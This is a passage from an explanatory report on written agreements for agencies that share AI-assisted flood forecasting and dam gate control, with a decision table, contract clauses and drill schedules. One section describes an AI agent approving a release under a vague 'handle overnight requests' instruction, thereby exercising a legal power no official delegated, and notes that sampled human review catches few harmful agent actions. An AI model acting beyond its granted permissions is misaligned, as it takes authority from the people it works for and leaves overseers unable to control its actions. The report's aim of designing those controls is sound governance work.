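Under the guidance, contracts should also require suppliers to disclose which AI features a product contains and to report any sign that those features could give bad advice or take inappropriate action. The operator should be able to switch the features off. CISA also advises asking whether the product can run without a constant connection to the supplier. Running without one would also help with updates, because a supplier that hosts the model may be able to replace it overnight.

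An AI system's logs should record the time, inputs, outputs and model version. Without the version, nobody will know whether the 22% came from the weather or from a model update. If only the supplier holds the logs, the dam authority may be unable to explain to a court why its gates opened.

These recommendations come from experienced agencies, not from trials, and CISA doesn't report whether operators who followed them had fewer accidents. Small agencies may also find them hard to follow. Cybersecurity Dive notes that many infrastructure providers, especially in the water sector, have no dedicated security staff, so there may be nobody to negotiate with a supplier or read the logs. Agencies that share a system could at least negotiate together.

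### When AI agents act for the agencies

An *AI agent* is software built around a large language model that plans a step towards a goal, carries it out with the tools available, checks the result and repeats. A forecasting model gives the dam authority a number. An agent could also write to the regulator, revise the release schedule and, if it had permission, open the gates.

Australia's industry department commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations. It distinguishes three situations. In the first, one organisation governs all the agents and can stop any of them. In the second, called *federated governance*, several organisations use agents under agreed rules, but none can control the whole system. In the third, agents operate on public infrastructure with no central authority. Public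 agencies that share a system would normally be in the second situation.

Suppose that at 02:00 the dam authority's agent asks for consent to a release and the regulator's agent replies "approved". Whether the regulator has consented depends on what it allowed its agent to do. If it had pre-authorised releases of that size, the agent only confirmed that the conditions were met. If it had told the agent only to "handle overnight requests", the agent may have exercised a legal power that no official meant to delegate. An agent's permissions should therefore be explicit and narrower than those of the officer it works for. For example, the regulator's agent might read forecasts and draft an answer, but a person would send any consent that goes beyond the pre-authorised conditions.

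Agents can also cause trouble together when each is following its own instructions correctly. Suppose a release would cut the chance of a flood from 30% to 18%. The dam authority's agent schedules a release whenever the forecast reaches 25% and cancels it when the forecast falls below 20%. The forecasting office's agent updates the forecast whenever the schedule changes:

1. The forecast is 30%, so the first agent schedules a release.
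2. The second agent includes the release, and the forecast falls to 18%.
3. The first agent cancels the release.
4. The forecast returns to 30%, and the cycle starts again.

Two duty officers would probably notice the cycle after the second telephone call, but the agents could repeat it hundreds of times before morning, sending the city a new forecast each time. The agencies could prevent this by basing the decision on a forecast that assumes no release, and by requiring a person to step in after two reversals. Neither agency could find the problem by testing its own agent alone. This kind of failure arises between agents, beyond any one organisation's controls, and Reid and colleagues give it as a reason to govern agents differently once they cross organisational boundaries.

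Officers can't review everything the agents do either. If the agents take 240 actions an hour and an officer can check ten, a random check has only about a 4% chance of catching a single harmful one. Errors also accumulate over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 82% of the time, if the errors are independent. Reid and colleagues point out that agents do best in software engineering, where tests reveal errors quickly. No test can quickly show whether tonight's release was right. Officers should therefore review the few actions that affect gates, warnings or consents, and strict permissions should limit the harm the other actions can do.

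The Australian framework is an analysis, not a test of controls or a statement of government policy. It is most useful where CISA's guidance is least detailed. An infrastructure owner can follow most of CISA's advice alone, because it controls its own equipment and contracts. Reid and colleagues examine who can act on each risk, and find that as agents cross more boundaries, the organisation that deployed them is less often the one that can act.

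In the river example, the dam authority could follow CISA's advice by switching off its agent and returning to manual control, but the regulator's agent might still treat an earlier request as active, and the city's agent might still be drafting warnings for a release that is no longer planned. The agencies would need a shared rule that switching off one agent cancels its open requests and notifies a person at each of the other agencies. CISA's advice to record AI activity under a separate identity would also help, because the dam authority could then see whether the consent in its log came from the regulator's duty officer or from a program.

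## What should the written agreement say?

The agreement should put the thresholds, deadlines and procedure for ending disputes from the river example in one table, because a duty officer woken by an alert at 2 a.m. has no time to look for them in separate documents.

### A working agreement for the river

This table is an illustration, and real agencies would need figures for their own river. Each percentage is the chance that the river will flood the town in the next 24 hours if nobody releases water.

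| Situation | Who gets the alert | Who decides | By when | Default on silence | Who may override | What goes in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Routine forecast** (below 5%) | Nobody, but every agency can see it | No decision needed | New forecast every hour | After two hours without a forecast, treat the feed as lost | Forecasting office's hydrologist may withdraw it | Forecast, inputs, model version |
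| **City warning** (5% or more) | City duty officer | City duty officer | Acknowledge in 5 minutes, decide in 30 | Call the deputy after 5 minutes; send a prewritten warning after 30 | City duty officer | Forecast, wording, time sent, or reason for not warning |
| **Early release** (25% or more) | Dam authority from 15%, regulator from 25%, city before the gates open | Dam authority, with the regulator's consent | Acknowledge in 5 minutes; dam authority decides in 40, regulator in 60 | Call the regulator's deputy, then its director; gates stay shut unless the release is pre-authorised | Dam authority's duty officer may reject any release | Forecast, size of release, both answers and their times |
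| **Disputed release** | Directors of the dam authority and the regulator | Regulator, whose last answer stands | The latest time a full release can start | The refusal stands | Nobody | Options, reasons, final answer |
| **Lost data feed** | All duty officers and staff at the dam | Each agency, for its own decisions | Forecasting office calls within 10 minutes | Automatic gate opening stops; dam staff follow standing instructions | Dam authority's duty officer | Last good reading, time of loss, calls |
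| **Suspected model error** | Forecasting office, then the other agencies | Each agency for its own use, forecasting office for everyone | Forecasting office answers within 30 minutes | Automatic gate opening stays off | Any duty officer may reject a forecast for his or her own agency | Model version, suspected fault, who suspended and restored what |
| **False public warning** | All duty officers | Any qualified city officer on shift | Stop the message at once, correct it within 10 minutes | The next qualified officer sends the correction | City duty officer, if the danger proves real | Times of warning, discovery, cancellation and correction |

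The defaults follow from the agencies' thresholds and legal powers. If the forecast reaches the city's threshold and nobody answers, a message the city wrote in advance goes out. A release needs the regulator's consent, so the gates stay shut if nobody answers, unless the regulator has already authorised that kind of release.

The deadline for a disputed release changes with the flood's expected arrival time. The system should calculate the deadline and show it to both directors so that they don't have to work it out over the phone at night.

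The *Seven Oaks Dam Water Control Manual*, for a dam in Southern California, includes standing instructions for operators who have lost contact with the operations centre. The operators must keep these instructions and the current year's list of people to notify at the dam, where they can still be read if the network fails.

Before they negotiate, the agencies could each fill in a blank copy of the table and compare the results. If the city expects the dam authority to tell riverside campsites about a release, and the dam authority expects the city to do it, they'll find out before a flood.

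### The clauses behind the table

It makes sense to keep the table in a separate document, because the agencies will want to change deadlines more often than they want their directors and lawyers to sign a new agreement. Robinson and colleagues describe how the San Diego road agencies started with a project charter and memoranda of understanding, then wrote an operational framework with the conditions for using each agency's equipment. The National Academies' *Broadening Integrated Corridor Management Stakeholders* similarly separates institutional arrangements, such as strategy and finance, from operational and technical ones.

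Someone also has to check that the software follows the table. The San Diego team's biggest challenge was getting the partners' engineering and operational input into the software design.

FEMA's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2024) with Fort Bend County, Texas, is a working example of the signed part of such an agreement. It lets the county send public alerts through the shared system that carried Hawaii's false missile warning.

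The agreement begins with its *legal basis*, a list of the statutes, regulations and executive order behind the system. It also requires the county to send alerts only within the area where it has authority to warn people. The river agencies should cite the law that supports each row of their table, because a row without one may describe a power that nobody has. The European Flood Awareness System also limits its role to fit its partners' legal powers. According to ECMWF, only member states may issue flood warnings, so the system shares its real-time forecasts only with partner authorities and the European Commission's services. This helps prevent conflicting warnings but keeps those forecasts from residents.

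For *deputies*, the Fort Bend agreement lists a main contact, an alternate and a technical contact, and allows five business days to report a change. That would be too slow for the river, because someone who left on a Friday could still be first on the list the following Thursday. Listing a duty telephone that passes from shift to shift would be safer, with two named deputies for each agency in case nobody answers.

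*Round-the-clock staffing* takes nearly five people per post, because a year has 8,760 hours and someone who works 40 hours a week for 46 weeks covers only 1,840 of them. With one post each, the four bodies on the river would need about 19 people. A small regulator might instead keep an officer on call and bring someone in for the night whenever the evening forecast is above 10%. The on-call officer would still have to cover floods that arrive with little warning.

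The *funding* clause in Fort Bend requires FEMA to pay for the central system and the county to pay for its own access. Funding is harder to settle in the river case, because the regulator needs night staff for a system that mainly benefits the town and the dam authority. The dam authority might offer to pay, but the law may not allow it, and the regulator could look less independent if it accepted. A fixed contribution from all the agencies, set in advance, would at least not depend on how often the regulator said yes.

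The agreement should guarantee every agency *access to logs* without the system operator's permission. FEMA's system records the user and the authority behind every message, and the county's own software must let users see past alerts. Each river agency should likewise be able to read the whole log without asking the forecasting office, because that office's model may be what is in dispute.

For *incident review*, the Fort Bend agreement requires whoever detects a security incident to write a report within five business days. The river agencies would also need a joint review, because each agency's report could show that the agency had done its part without any report explaining why the warning was late.

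The agreement also expires after at most three years, and FEMA then withdraws the county's access unless both sides renew. The 2024 document is dated April and replaces one from June 2021, so the county probably had about two months left when the paperwork began. An expiry date makes agencies reread what they signed, but they should not lose flood alerts because of late paperwork. On the river, only the permission for automatic gate opening should expire, preferably in the dry season, while forecasts and alerts continue.

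The Fort Bend agreement also includes software requirements that could have helped in Hawaii. The county's software must show clearly whether it is in live or test mode, support templates, and let users cancel an alert without re-entering everything. But the main clauses set no deadline for FEMA to answer an urgent call, even though Hawaii's first call went unanswered.

### How the agreement compares with official guidance

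The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has published eight practices for agencies that work together. GAO's *Government Performance Management* (2023) bases them on research literature, interviews with nine specialists and six experienced senior officials, and 58 of its earlier reports. The practices are informed advice and are not based on a controlled comparison of agencies that did and didn't follow them.

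Several of GAO's questions apply to the river. It asks whether the agencies have agreed on who does what, how they will make decisions, what their terms mean, and whether the law permits them to fund one another. Shared definitions matter in practice. GAO found that nuclear cleanup sites under a single department interpreted "research and development" differently, so the department couldn't be sure it was collecting consistent information. Flood agencies could have the same trouble if the city uses "flood" to mean water in the streets and the forecasting office uses it to mean water above a gauge mark.

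GAO also asks whether there is a lead agency. It accepts shared leadership if the roles are clear, as they are in the table, but somebody still has to call meetings and chase late answers. The forecasting office is the obvious choice because it already deals with everyone. The other agencies could take turns chairing reviews of the forecasting office's model, since it shouldn't chair those itself.

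According to GAO, written agreements work best when agencies regularly monitor and update them. GAO criticised the Departments of State and Commerce for issuing guidance on a joint programme without a way to keep it current. It accepts that some collaborations don't need a formal agreement. A system that can open a dam's gates does need one, though an exchange of rainfall data might not.

None of GAO's questions covers response times, failures to respond or overrides. This is understandable because the guidance is for federal programmes of every kind, but agencies could follow all eight practices and still have no rule for what to do when a call goes unanswered at 2 a.m.

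### What if something happens that isn't in the table?

The table will leave something out, however long it becomes. Economists have studied the same problem in business contracts. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) describes real contracts as ambiguous and missing important things. He and Sanford Grossman therefore asked who has the right to decide about whatever is missing. They called this the *residual control right* and argued that owning an asset means holding this right over it.

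Hart's example is a power plant built next to a coal mine. The contract requires pure coal but can't list every possible impurity. Years later, the mine's owner may be entitled to supply coal with a lot of ash, and can charge the plant's owner heavily for anything better. If the plant's owner expects this, they may decide not to build beside the mine, so the gap in the contract can do harm before any dispute begins.

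This could happen on the river too. Suppose the dam authority is considering a new outlet that releases water gently enough to spare most of the fish. The outlet is worth building only if the regulator will consent to its use. If the agreement doesn't mention new equipment, the dam authority may never build the outlet, for fear that the regulator will demand further concessions once the money is spent. The agencies could avoid this by agreeing on the conditions for consent before construction starts.

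The comparison with business has limits. A power plant can buy the mine, but the dam authority can't buy the regulator's legal powers. Hart's early models also assume that the parties can renegotiate efficiently once they see what the contract omitted, whereas the river agencies may have only an hour. They therefore need to settle beforehand who will decide, and could use a clause like this:

> If this agreement does not cover an event, each agency keeps the decisions that the law gives it. Where the law is unclear about who decides, the dam authority decides about the gates and the city decides about warnings. Their directors make these decisions while more than five hours remain before the expected harm, and their duty officers make them after that. The agency that decides must tell the others within 15 minutes. Its decision ends after 12 hours unless all the agencies' directors renew it.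 Within 30 days, the agencies must add the event to the table or record why they have not.

Suppose a tanker truck crashes at 23:30 and spills diesel into the reservoir. The flood is due at 04:00, and the regulator has already agreed to a small release. Opening the gates could now carry diesel into the town, while keeping them shut would give up some protection from the flood. The table has no row for this. Under the clause, the dam authority's duty officer decides, because less than five hours remain. If she keeps the gates shut, she must tell the city by 23:45, since the city may have based its warning on a release. Her decision expires at 11:30 the next morning, by which time the directors can meet with a pollution expert. If she wanted a larger release, she would still need the regulator's consent.

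The switch from directors to duty officers follows another idea in Hart's lecture, Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton's finding that it can be best for control to depend on circumstances. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found such terms in real contracts between start-ups and their investors. For example, an investor might gain control of the board if earnings fell below a stated level. The trigger has to be something that both sides can verify, such as "less than five hours before the expected harm", provided everyone uses the same forecast. If the agreement said "in an emergency" instead, the officers could disagree about whether there was one.

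According to VoxEU, an economics website, an objection to the theory by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole led Hart to change his research agenda. Roughly, they argued that people who can foresee what they stand to gain or lose don't have to describe every event in advance, because they can agree on a procedure for handling events as they occur. This challenges Hart's explanation of ownership, but it is compatible with a clause like the one above, which doesn't mention diesel. Agencies would struggle to use the more elaborate procedures in that literature, which often rely on payments between the parties.

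US law already gives one party the interim decision for some dams. Under eCFR's *Flood Control Regulations*, the Army Corps of Engineers and the owner of a covered dam sign an agreement on how to operate it for flood control. If they can't agree on a plan, the Corps' plan is official until they resolve their differences. This avoids leaving the dam without a plan, but it has no time limit, so the Corps has less reason than the owner to compromise. That may be acceptable where Congress has given flood control to the Corps. On the river, an open-ended power could turn an improvised one-night arrangement into a permanent transfer of authority, so the clause ends the decision after 12 hours.

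An agreement can also give officials some discretion, as long as it states the limits. Seqwater's *Manual of Operational Procedures for Flood Mitigation* (2024) covers the Wivenhoe and Somerset dams in Queensland, Australia. Revision 7 had a section called "Reasonable Discretion". According to the Bushfire and Natural Hazards CRC, a research centre, an inquiry recommended that Seqwater consider how much discretion its flood engineers should have, when they could use it, and when they might release water early because of a forecast. Revision 17, in December 2023, dealt with most of the recommendations from reports on the 2022 floods, along with lessons from staff training.

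### How to test the agreement

The river agencies can borrow a schedule for drills from the American flood regulations. Some floodwalls have road openings that crews close with temporary barriers. For practice, the crews must put up at least one barrier a year, and each barrier at least once every three years. They must also practise with every barrier when key operating staff change. The operating manual has to estimate how long an experienced crew needs to put the barriers up. On the river, three drills a year would cover all seven rows of the table within three years, with extra drills after changes in senior staff.

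FEMA tests its users more often, requiring each authority to compose and send a message in a training environment every month. It may suspend an authority that misses two months in a row. According to FEMA's *Alerting Authorities* page, the tests are meant to increase proficiency and reduce errors. But authorities can choose when to do the test, so it shows that somebody can send a message, not that anyone would answer an unexpected call at night.

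Some of the river drills should be unannounced, with every message clearly marked as a drill. An observer should time each step and note when the dam authority first calls the regulator, because each agency can meet its own deadlines and the combined response can still be too late. In some drills, the first person on the list should deliberately not answer, to test whether the deputies do.

The simplest measure of performance is the share of alerts that each agency acknowledges within five minutes. Automatic read receipts shouldn't count, and to acknowledge an alert, officers should have to repeat the forecast and the time the flood is due. The agencies should report figures for storms separately from those for quiet periods.

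The agencies also need enough tests to draw a conclusion. An agency that answers only 78% of test calls still has about a 1 in 20 chance of answering all 12 monthly tests in a year. Showing with 95% confidence that an agency answers at least 95% of calls would take 59 successes in a row, which means almost five years of monthly tests or just over a year of weekly ones. Weekly test calls would also reveal wrong telephone numbers.

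Reviewing overrides takes more judgement. Reviewers should ask what a competent hydrologist would have recommended with the information available that night, preferably before they learn how the storm turned out.

Suppose the system makes 400 recommendations in a year, from small gate changes to warnings. Staff override 20 of them, and reviewers find that 12 of these overrides corrected an error and eight created one, so the overrides helped slightly. The reviewers also check a random 38 of the 380 recommendations that staff accepted, and find two that staff should have overridden. If the rest are similar, staff missed about 20 errors, more than the 12 they corrected.

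That estimate is rough because the sample had only 38 cases, and the true number could be anything from a handful to more than 60. The agencies could check every accepted recommendation that involved a large release or a public warning, and keep the random sample for routine ones. If staff often miss errors, the reviewers should find out why before ordering more training, since some officers may have noticed the problem but thought they weren't allowed to object.
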